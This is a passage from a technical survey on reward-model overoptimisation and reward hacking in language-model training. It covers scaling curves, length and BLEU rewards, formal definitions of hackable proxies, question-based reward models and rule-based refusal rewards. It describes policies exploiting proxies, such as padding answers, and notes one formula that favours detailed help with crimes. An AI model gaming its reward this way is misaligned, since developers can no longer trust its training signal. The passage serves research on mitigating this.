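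Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small *d*, where its slope becomes infinite, but it worked better than the alternatives they tried.

The two coefficients plausibly reflect different kinds of error. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then half of any gain in the proxy is real, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in quality mostly to patterns that hold in the training data but not outside it. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation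 then produces answers that are much too long.

For both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count grew. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, so the advantage of a larger proxy came almost entirely from its lower β. This means its errors did less damage under optimisation.

More training data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. It gave a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

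Two other results were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any faster. The usual KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

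Larger reward models may be more robust to optimisation only because they are more accurate. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, a small model as accurate as a large one would be just as safe to optimise against.

### Later tests of the curves

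Everything in the 2022 experiment was small by current standards, but the rise and fall has since appeared in quite different settings. Direct alignment methods train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge quality, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described these methods' results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, which fits the explanation of β above.

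In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used questions with known answers, so they didn't need a gold model. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

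Their remedy is a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its prediction error is larger on unusual answers, so they subtract that error from the reward. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.1%. Ignoring the reward and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error scored 80.3%, and on the harder tasks it scored 22.1%, against 11.0% for the combined method. The small network uses the reward model's own features, so it isn't an independent simple classifier. But the result suggests that a small network that detects unusual answers can provide some of the protection people seek from a larger reward model.

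Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They wanted the rule for data that the 2022 study had not found. Their argument starts from the fact that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. If a fraction *p* of these is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the top one from about 2*pM* answers it has evidence about. The highest of *N* draws from a normal distribution grows roughly with the square root of ln *N*, so the possible gain is limited to

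$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is again the KL divergence. Once *K* passes the logarithm of the relevant data, more optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm.

In the experiment, the peak gold score grew about as slowly as the formula implies. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. But a curve in ln *M* explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted this proxy slightly better, so the exact form is uncertain. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Some of the apparent benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

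The theory has no term for the size of the reward model. It assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models have to generalise from the answers in their training data to new ones, and extra capacity would be expected to help with this. The bound limits what the data can support, and it doesn't contradict the 2022 finding on size.

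### Accuracy before training and quality after it

Several experiments suggest that choosing a reward model by its test score is unreliable, at least for reinforcement learning. Any advantage of larger reward models may therefore not come from higher accuracy alone.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points. The factuality model's accuracy, for example, ranged from 64% to 77%. The language models did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate ones caused overfitting.

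This is fairly weak evidence. Reward models also judged the final answers, and their accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% on the three tasks were hardly better than those of the best models tested. The proposed mechanism also varies by task. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the most successful one gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but less variable rewards for factuality. All the reward models had the same architecture and size, so the study doesn't show whether a smaller one would have been good enough.

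*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* explains why an accurate reward model can still be poor for training. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because the policy learns from differences between the scores of its own answers. If a reward model gives three likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking may be perfect, but the differences are too small for the policy to learn much from them. Rescaling all the scores to a standard range may not help, since most of that range could be taken up by answers the policy almost never gives.

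The researchers call this spread the reward variance, and prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of seven reward functions: five proxies, the gold reward, and a compressed version of the gold reward that kept its rankings but moved its scores closer together. After one pass through the data, improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The compressed version ranked every pair correctly but still did much worse than less accurate proxies. For about the first two passes, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

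The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since one of the seven reward models was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. With longer training, the proxies levelled off sooner than the gold reward, and quality sometimes fell. More accurate reward models also usually reached a given quality with less KL divergence, which helps reconcile the study with that of Gao and colleagues, who plotted quality against divergence. Variance largely determines how fast a policy improves, while accuracy matters more for how far it can improve before the reward becomes misleading. In best-of-*n*, where only the ranking counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

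Size doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *RewardBench 2* asks a reward model to find the one correct answer among four, for most of its 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores about 25%. These were some of its results in mid-2025:

| Reward model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, built on Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 78.4 |
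| Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 | 4 billion | 75.5 |
| Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 72.8 |

When one developer trained two sizes of model from the same family, the larger one scored higher, as the 2022 trend would suggest. Across developers, a model with 8 billion parameters beat models about nine times its size, as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5), a general language model used as a judge. Training data and method can evidently matter more than a large difference in size.

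Such scores still need checking against training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies after training.

### Simple classifiers on frozen embeddings

Developers can leave the large network unchanged and train any small classifier, not just a linear head, to score answers. The classifier takes the network's embedding of a prompt and answer, a list of numbers that represents the text. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) asked whether an ordinary binary classifier could score answers in place of a Bradley–Terry model.

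Public rankings of chatbots use Bradley–Terry in much easier conditions. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 chatbots and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, which is too little to estimate its strength, so the model has to learn from the embeddings what good answers have in common.

The classifier method treats the two answers in each pair as separate examples, labelling the preferred one 1 and the rejected one 0. Any standard classifier, such as a decision tree or a small neural network, can then learn to predict the labels, and its score for a new answer serves as the reward. If it mislabels 10% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones, it gets both labels right in at least 80% of pairs. The labels are crude, because a good answer that lost to a better one still gets a 0. But with enough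 data the classifier learns roughly how likely an answer is to win, and that likelihood is higher for better answers.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two data sets, six levels of labelling noise and four amounts of annotation. They conclude that classifiers are an effective alternative and more flexible, since they don't need the paired structure. This supports using a simpler training method on top of a language model, but it doesn't show how much performance a reward model loses when its network stays frozen, because the main comparison is between ways of learning from embeddings.

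Their theoretical case also rests on the claim that a reward only needs to rank answers correctly. That is enough for best-of-*n*, but given the results on reward variance, a classifier that ranks answers well could still make reinforcement learning slow if it gives most of the policy's answers nearly the same score.

### Small networks and readable rules

The smallest proxy that Gao and colleagues kept still had about 3 million parameters, and a classifier on embeddings is no easier to audit than a probe on activations. These experiments therefore measure how much worse reward models perform with fewer parameters, but none of them tests a reward that a person can read in full.

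A ten-line rule is not necessarily worse than a small network, even though small networks do worse than large ones. A small network learns from the same comparisons as a large one and tends to pick up a cruder version of the same patterns, including scoring long answers higher. Someone writing a rule can ignore length or penalise it. In at least one case, a hand-written reward for chat models did better in training than its accuracy score would suggest.

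## Hand-written reward functions for chat models

Kim and Seo (2024) introduced that hand-written reward in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* to find out what a neural reward model rewards. They built a formula from features such as length and relevance, trained a chat model to score well on it, and checked whether a large reward model's score also rose.

### The formula

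The formula uses four quantities:

- Length is the number of words in the answer divided by 100.
- Variety is the share of the answer's trigrams (runs of three consecutive words) that are different from one another.
- Query relevance compares the answer with the question. Contriever, a neural network made for search, turns each text into an embedding, and the dot product of the two embeddings is the score.
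- Reference relevance compares the answer with a reference answer from the data set in the same way.

Which of them count depends on the question:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \text{length} \times \text{variety} \times \text{query relevance} & \text{if the question is open-ended} \\ \text{variety} \times F(\text{reference relevance}) & \text{if it is closed} \end{cases}$$

*F* stretches reference relevance to cover the same range as length, which keeps the two branches on a similar scale.

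Suppose a policy answers one of the open-ended questions, "How can I make a good first impression?", with "Smile, listen well and ask questions. Smile, listen well and stay calm." The answer has 12 words, so its length is 0.12. It has ten trigrams, but "smile listen well" and "listen well and" both occur twice, so only eight are different and its variety is 0.8. If Contriever gives a relevance of 0.5 (a made-up value), the reward is 0.12 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.048.

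An answer of *n* words has *n* − 2 trigrams, so length times variety is approximately the number of different trigrams divided by 100. Pasting the answer twice doubles its length but adds only two new trigrams, where the copies meet. If relevance stays the same, the reward rises only slightly, to 0.055. Twelve unrelated words with no repetition would get 0.12 for length times variety, more than the sensible answer's 0.096, and only the relevance score could keep them from scoring higher overall. This part of the formula is auditable because anyone can work this out before training starts.

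The relevance scores and the choice of branch cannot be audited in this way, because both come from neural networks. Kim and Seo had GPT-4 sort the questions into open and closed, and when they checked 100 of its decisions by hand, they agreed with about 83. The distinction is blurry. For example, GPT-4 classed "How do you heal cuticles?" as closed and "How can I deodorize clothes without washing them?" as open. The formula needs no human comparisons, but a person can audit only part of it.

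### Training against the formula

Kim and Seo fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then trained it for up to 5,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using either the full formula or a part of it as the reward. Every 500 steps, the model answered 805 test prompts, and scores from StarlingRM, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, served as the gold standard for judging the answers. They repeated the experiment with the AlpacaFarm data set.

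With length alone as the reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run, while the length reward kept rising. This is the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Adding variety to the reward made the fall much smaller. When query relevance was added as well, the gold score mostly kept rising, and with the full formula it rose almost without interruption. Query relevance alone did about as badly as length alone.

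The Spearman correlation between formula score and gold score is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. On the two data sets it was −0.66 and −0.58 for length alone, 0.05 and 0.63 with variety added, 0.86 on both with query relevance, and 0.99 and 0.97 for the full formula. Each figure summarises only about ten checks of one run. With ten checks, 0.99 means that a single neighbouring pair was out of order. The correlation also doesn't measure how far the gold score rose. In longer runs of 10,000 steps on two other models, the gold score generally rose with the formula score but levelled off after about 5,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 2,000 for the 13-billion one.

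Like Gao and colleagues' gold model, StarlingRM is a neural network that can be wrong, so other tests are a useful check. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. SuperNI is a collection of language tasks, scored by word overlap with reference answers. The table shows these results alongside each reward's accuracy at picking the better of two answers on the original RewardBench.

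| Reward used in training | RewardBench accuracy | AlpacaEval, Anthropic data | MT-Bench, Anthropic data | AlpacaEval, AlpacaFarm | SuperNI, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 15.9 | 3.9 | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| Length | 52.2 | 16.9 | 3.4 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length × variety | 51.2 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 41.6 | 13.1 |
| Length × variety × query relevance | 45.4 | 23.2 | 4.0 | 41.5 | 22.6 |
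| Full formula | 59.5 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 37.2 | 34.9 |
| UltraRM, 13 billion parameters | 70.6 | 28.0 | 4.2 | 34.1 | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM, 34 billion parameters | 85.1 | 29.1 | 4.3 | 44.0 | 17.3 |

The formula is far less accurate than both neural models. When used for training, it scored about five points below both on AlpacaEval with the Anthropic data, and seven points below StarlingRM on AlpacaFarm. It beat UltraRM on AlpacaFarm and led on MT-Bench, though a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 on a set of 80 two-part questions is too small to mean much. It was the only reward that didn't make the policy worse on SuperNI.

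Kim and Seo added features to the formula one at a time while watching the gold score on the AlpacaEval prompts, so AlpacaEval isn't a fully independent test. The closed branch also had reference answers, which the neural reward models didn't, and it rewards closeness to a reference, which is roughly what SuperNI measures. The branching does seem to matter, since assigning questions to the branches at random lowered the AlpacaEval score from 37.2 to 34.8 and the SuperNI score from 34.9 to 28.4.

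The strangest result in the table is for the reward that combines length, variety and query relevance. It does worse than chance on RewardBench, yet training on it raised AlpacaEval by 18 points on AlpacaFarm. This is probably mostly because RewardBench covers more than chat. The reward was right on 83.5% of the easier chat questions, and its low total comes from harder chat, safety and reasoning. The full formula scored 57.0% on reasoning and 62.3% on safety, compared with 90.6% and 86.5% for StarlingRM.

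Kim and Seo studied general helpfulness, and they warn that results for reasoning, coding or harmlessness might have been entirely different. The formula is a problem for safety because, when someone makes an open-ended request for help with a crime, it rewards a long and detailed answer far more than a short refusal.

### Length as the whole reward

The fall in the gold score under a length-only reward seems to contradict *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which found that such a reward reproduced most of the gain from a trained reward model. The paper used language models in place of human judges to compare each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on three data sets. Policies trained with the usual reward model won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time, and those trained with the length-only reward won 56%, 59% and 64%.

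They also sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the neural reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, only 2% of the total gain remained once length was held fixed. On a set of technical questions 53% remained, so the reward model there had learned much besides length.

Their length reward had a different shape from Kim and Seo's, however:

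$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1 \right|$$

*L* is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT (a token is a word or part of one). An answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, and one of 312 tokens gets 0. In Kim and Seo's version, doubling an answer's length always doubles its reward.

Singhal and colleagues also used shorter runs, usually 150 to 200 steps, and saw no improvement when they tried up to 400. Kim and Seo suggest that length helps only early in training, and that the earlier study stopped before the decline. The step counts aren't directly comparable, since Singhal and colleagues used 64 answers per step and Kim and Seo apparently used between 8 and 32. The earlier runs ended after about 10,000 to 13,000 answers, and the gold score in the later study began to fall somewhere between 8,000 and 48,000 answers. These figures are compatible with Kim and Seo's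 suggestion but don't prove it, because nobody ran the capped reward for longer or added a cap to the uncapped one.

The choice of judge explains some of the difference too. Kim and Seo's length-only policy wrote answers averaging 351 tokens, up from 126 before training, and a smaller share of its sentences was relevant. GPT-4 still preferred its answers to the starting model's 67.5% of the time on one 80-question benchmark. An evaluation that used only such a judge would have missed most of the damage.

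Even in the 2023 study, the gains from length-only training didn't come from length alone. The longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, while answers from length-only training won 56% despite being shorter. Removing the KL penalty from that training cut its win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty blocked repetitive padding, which is very unlikely under the starting model, and so led the policy to reach the target length by adding description. On this account, the simple reward worked because the penalty also used a large language model to measure, in effect, how normal the text was.

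### Word overlap with a reference answer

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tried an even older formula. BLEU is a measure from machine translation that counts how many of an answer's words and phrases also occur in a reference answer:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p*₁ is the share of the answer's single words that match the reference, *p*₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. *B* penalises short answers. It is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − 100/50), or about 0.37, if the answer has 50 words and the reference has 100.

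Researchers have long regarded BLEU as a poor measure for open-ended writing, where two good answers may share few phrases. But on 889 prompts with human preferences, BLEU picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time when it had five references from language models. A reward model with 8 billion parameters managed 76.7%, and always choosing the longer answer managed 65.1%. (The paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6% for a 27-billion-parameter reward model.)

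These results depended heavily on which model wrote the references. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU matched human judgements over 72% of the time. With one from a model of half a billion parameters, it matched them 60.9% of the time, which is worse than using length alone. The formula is readable, but most of the judgement about what makes a good answer comes from the reference, which a large language model wrote in these tests.

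Chang and colleagues trained three models on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. These prompts came from a pool made up mostly of writing tasks, and people wrote about 45% of the pool's references. The training method was group relative policy optimisation, which generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The figures below are averages over four benchmarks, on which a language model judged the answers.

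| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |

BLEU came close to the reward model on two of the three models and was clearly worse on the smallest. The results with a random reward show that the gains didn't come from training on just any reward. On Llama, plain imitation of the references beat both forms of reinforcement learning.

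Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen models without knowing which model had written which answer. One found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second co-author preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in the remaining 47.5%. The BLEU-trained model scored better for factual accuracy on two of three question sets and about the same on the third.

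Scoring with BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than scoring with the reward model. BLEU may also be a better target than length, because its highest score goes to a word-for-word copy of the reference, which is a good answer if the reference is good, while a length score has no such end point. But a policy has no access to the references for new questions and will hardly ever reproduce one, so the quality of its answers depends on which imperfect answers score well. Earlier attempts to train translation systems on BLEU often led to unstable training and worse output. Chang and colleagues made one pass through their 5,000 prompts and didn't report quality at increasing levels of optimisation, so their results don't show whether BLEU has a turning point like the one for length. They also note that BLEU is weak in mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

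### Leaving things out of a reward

All these formulas ignore most of what makes an answer good. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a reward can leave things out without any risk. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

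$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy is *unhackable* if switching from one policy to another never raises the proxy value while lowering the true value. A *simplification* is an unhackable proxy that turns at least one difference in true value into a tie and keeps every existing tie. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same value, which makes it safe but useless.

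The paper's first example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable. If it rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also go wrong by ignoring differences in value. Suppose it gives 1 for every room. This is harmless if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the last is worth 3, the proxy scores cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the last one. As a rough guide, the things a proxy leaves out must together matter less than any single thing it includes.

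That guide works for a robot that definitely does or doesn't clean each room, but it fails once policies can act at random. Suppose policies A, B and C are truly worth 10, 9 and 0, and a proxy gives them 1, 0 and 0. The proxy ties B and C but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. Now add a policy that tosses a coin and follows A or C. The proxy gives it 0.5, more than B's 0, but its true value is 5, less than B's 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all policies, including random ones, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Looking only at policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid this problem.

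Language models sample their words at random, so no simplified reward for them can be unhackable in this sense. The theorem applies equally to neural reward models, which also never rank every policy perfectly, so it gives no reason to prefer either hand-written or neural rewards.

With a finite list of policies, safe proxies do exist. As long as two policies on the list behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of its ranking. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Before any two policies can swap places they have to tie, and stopping at the first tie gives the proxy. (The path has to avoid the point where all policies tie.)

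A simplification is harder to find because it must also preserve existing ties between policies. One exists only if the policies' behaviour varies in at least two more independent directions than the differences between tied policies span.

The smallest example in the paper has two states, which can be pictured as rooms 0 and 1. At each step the agent stays or moves to the other room. It is equally likely to start in either, and each reward counts half as much as the one before. In the proxy, staying in room 0 pays 0, moving from 0 to 1 pays 3, moving back pays 2 and staying in room 1 pays 1. Let the true reward be the same except that staying in room 1 pays 1.5, an invented figure that fits the paper's ordering. An agent that always stays put earns nothing if it starts in room 0, and 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3 if it starts in room 1, for an average of 1.5. The four policies without randomness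 come out like this:

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to room 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always stay put | 1.5 | 1 |
| Always go to room 1 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Always switch rooms | 5 | 5 |

The proxy merges the two worst policies and keeps the rest in order, so it is a non-trivial simplification. Merging the middle two instead is impossible. Whatever the rewards, the four values in this environment satisfy

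$$2J_{\text{go to 0}} + 2J_{\text{go to 1}} = 3J_{\text{stay}} + J_{\text{switch}}$$

If staying put and going to room 1 both have the value *v*, then going to room 0 must be worth the average of *v* and the value of switching. But going to room 0 is supposed to be the worst policy and switching the best, so this is possible only if all four policies have the same value. Even with four policies, a designer can't freely choose which distinctions to drop.

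Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues some excellent policy that training would never find, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test. Under this test, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour is hacked if optimising it gives a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. If SuperNI were the true reward, Kim and Seo's length reward and StarlingRM would fail this test, and the full formula would pass. If AlpacaEval were the true reward, all three would pass.

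This version allows a guarantee that weakens with distance. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the correlation is *r* and train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with it. With both rewards rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on the base policy's behaviour, and the proxy's average set to zero, they prove that

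$$\text{true improvement} \ge r\,g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

where *g* is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1. If χ² is 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the policy had to move further to get the same gain, so that χ² is 5, the bound is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the true reward may have fallen. The bound applies to written formulas and neural networks alike.

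In one version of the method, the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The worst case is then a short list of weights, which shows a person which features the policy would neglect. The method had better worst-case results than the earlier approach in tests in five simulated environments, but these tests did not include chat models.

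## Reward models that add up answers to plain questions

Several research groups have split the reward into two parts. A language model, called the grader, answers a fixed list of questions about each response, and a short formula with one weight per question then adds up the answers. The grader is needed because a written formula can count words and repeated phrases but can't determine whether an answer is true or a refusal is rude. A language model can judge both, with some mistakes.

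### Fourteen scores and fourteen weights

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built such a model for general helpfulness. Their grader reads a conversation and scores the reply from 1 to 10 on one question at a time. For factuality, 1 means "egregiously incorrect" and 10 means "fully correct". The thirteen questions cover helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the person's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, detail, bias, repetition, excessive length, attention to the person's context, and attention to their individual preferences. 10 is always the best score, even for faults such as bias. The model also uses a fourteenth feature, the reply's length, which needs no grader.

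The researchers rescale each feature so that the training replies average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A logistic regression then learns the weights λ from human comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_c \lambda_c (s_c(A) - s_c(B))}}$$

Here $s_c(A)$ is reply A's rescaled score on feature *c*. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a weighted sum of fourteen numbers as the reward.

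In one of their examples, someone asks for some history of the Mona Lisa. Reply A places the painting in the Louvre and attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci. Reply B credits a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. With GPT-3.5 as the grader, the weights and the five scores that Go and colleagues print for this pair give A the following lead:

| Feature | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Contribution to A's lead |
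|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.258 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.880 | 0.239 | 0.118 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.264 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 2.588 | −0.239 | 0.122 |
| Total | | | | 0.762 |

Using only these five features, the formula gives A a 68% chance of being the preferred reply. It also shows that about a third of A's lead comes from factuality, a kind of breakdown that ordinary neural reward models don't provide.

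### Picking the best of many replies

Go and colleagues trained their models on 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and, separately, on 20,000 from SHP, a collection of forum posts and replies. They used two graders, GPT-3.5 and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Flan-T5-XL into a standard reward model that outputs a single score.

The overoptimisation test uses Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. Two existing neural reward models, trained on larger data sets, served as gold models and labelled the comparisons. Each proxy was trained on those labels and then picked the best of up to 256 replies to each of 100 prompts. The gap between proxy and gold scores widened with more replies for every proxy, but for the question-based proxies it widened less and the two scores began to diverge later.

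The researchers summarised this with the rank correlation between the average proxy score and the average gold score as the number of replies grew. They also measured a win rate without the gold labels by having Claude 2 compare each reward model's top pick from 16 replies with a random reply from the same 16.

| Reward model | Correlation with gold, Anthropic data | Correlation with gold, SHP | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, SHP |
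|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-3.5 grader | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Questions, Flan-T5 grader | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard model on Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Existing neural model, more data | – | – | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The 0.057 on SHP means that the standard model's rising score was almost no guide to whether the gold score was rising. The near-perfect figures for GPT-3.5 are weaker evidence than they seem, because cost limited that grader to 16 replies, where there is much less room to go wrong. Even 256 replies amount to only about 4.5 nats of KL divergence, against the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached, and nobody trained a policy against these models. The results are therefore decent evidence of robustness to moderate optimisation, but robustness to heavy optimisation remains an open question.

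The win rates are also somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Claude 2, the judge, was told to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. These match four of the thirteen questions almost word for word, which gives an advantage to a reward that adds up those questions. On SHP, the Flan-T5 version's lead over the standard model is smaller than the standard errors.

The last row of the table also suggests that the advantage depends on having little data, since an ordinary neural model with more training data beat both question-based models on the Anthropic data. A model with fourteen weights can be trained on few examples, and question-based models trained on separate halves of the data agreed closely once each had about 500 comparisons. Standard models agreed much less closely, especially with small data sets.

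It isn't clear how much adding up the answers contributes. With Flan-T5 as the grader, the win rate was 70.7% using the helpfulness question alone, 75.4% using six features (five questions and the reply's length), and 74.2% using all fourteen, with standard errors of around three points. Most of the gain over the standard model's 58.8% therefore came from asking a language model one broad question instead of fine-tuning it on a modest data set. The other thirteen features may add a few points of quality, but they are more useful for showing where a score comes from.

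### OpenAI's rules for refusing

Such questions suit safety training because developers often know exactly what a good refusal looks like. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that OpenAI researchers built after problems with human ratings. In one experiment, some annotators had favoured replies that gave an American suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

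The questions are 21 yes-or-no statements, called propositions. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, says the model can't comply, criticises the user's morals, gives a complete and accurate answer, or contains disallowed content. The grader can output only "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" becomes the feature.

Which propositions are desirable depends on the request:

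- A request for help with a crime calls for a hard refusal, with a short apology, a statement of inability and nothing else.
- A message from someone who wants to harm themselves calls for a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help.
- A harmless request calls for a full answer, even if it looks suspicious. One example asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

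The propositions also combine into five classes, from "ideal" down to "disallowed". The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of its propositions, rescaled so that the five class probabilities sum to 1. Counting these class probabilities, a hard refusal has 20 features, a soft refusal 23 and a harmless request 18.

The weighted sum doesn't replace the neural reward model. Mu and colleagues add it to the score of a reward model that had learned only about helpfulness:

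$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is feature *i* and $w_i$ is its weight. To fit the weights, they had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, at known levels of quality. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with a flaw such as moralising, and one reply that complies. For every pair in which one reply should rank higher, the penalty is

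$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better}))$$

so it disappears once the better reply leads by a full point. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of request turned out to be enough.

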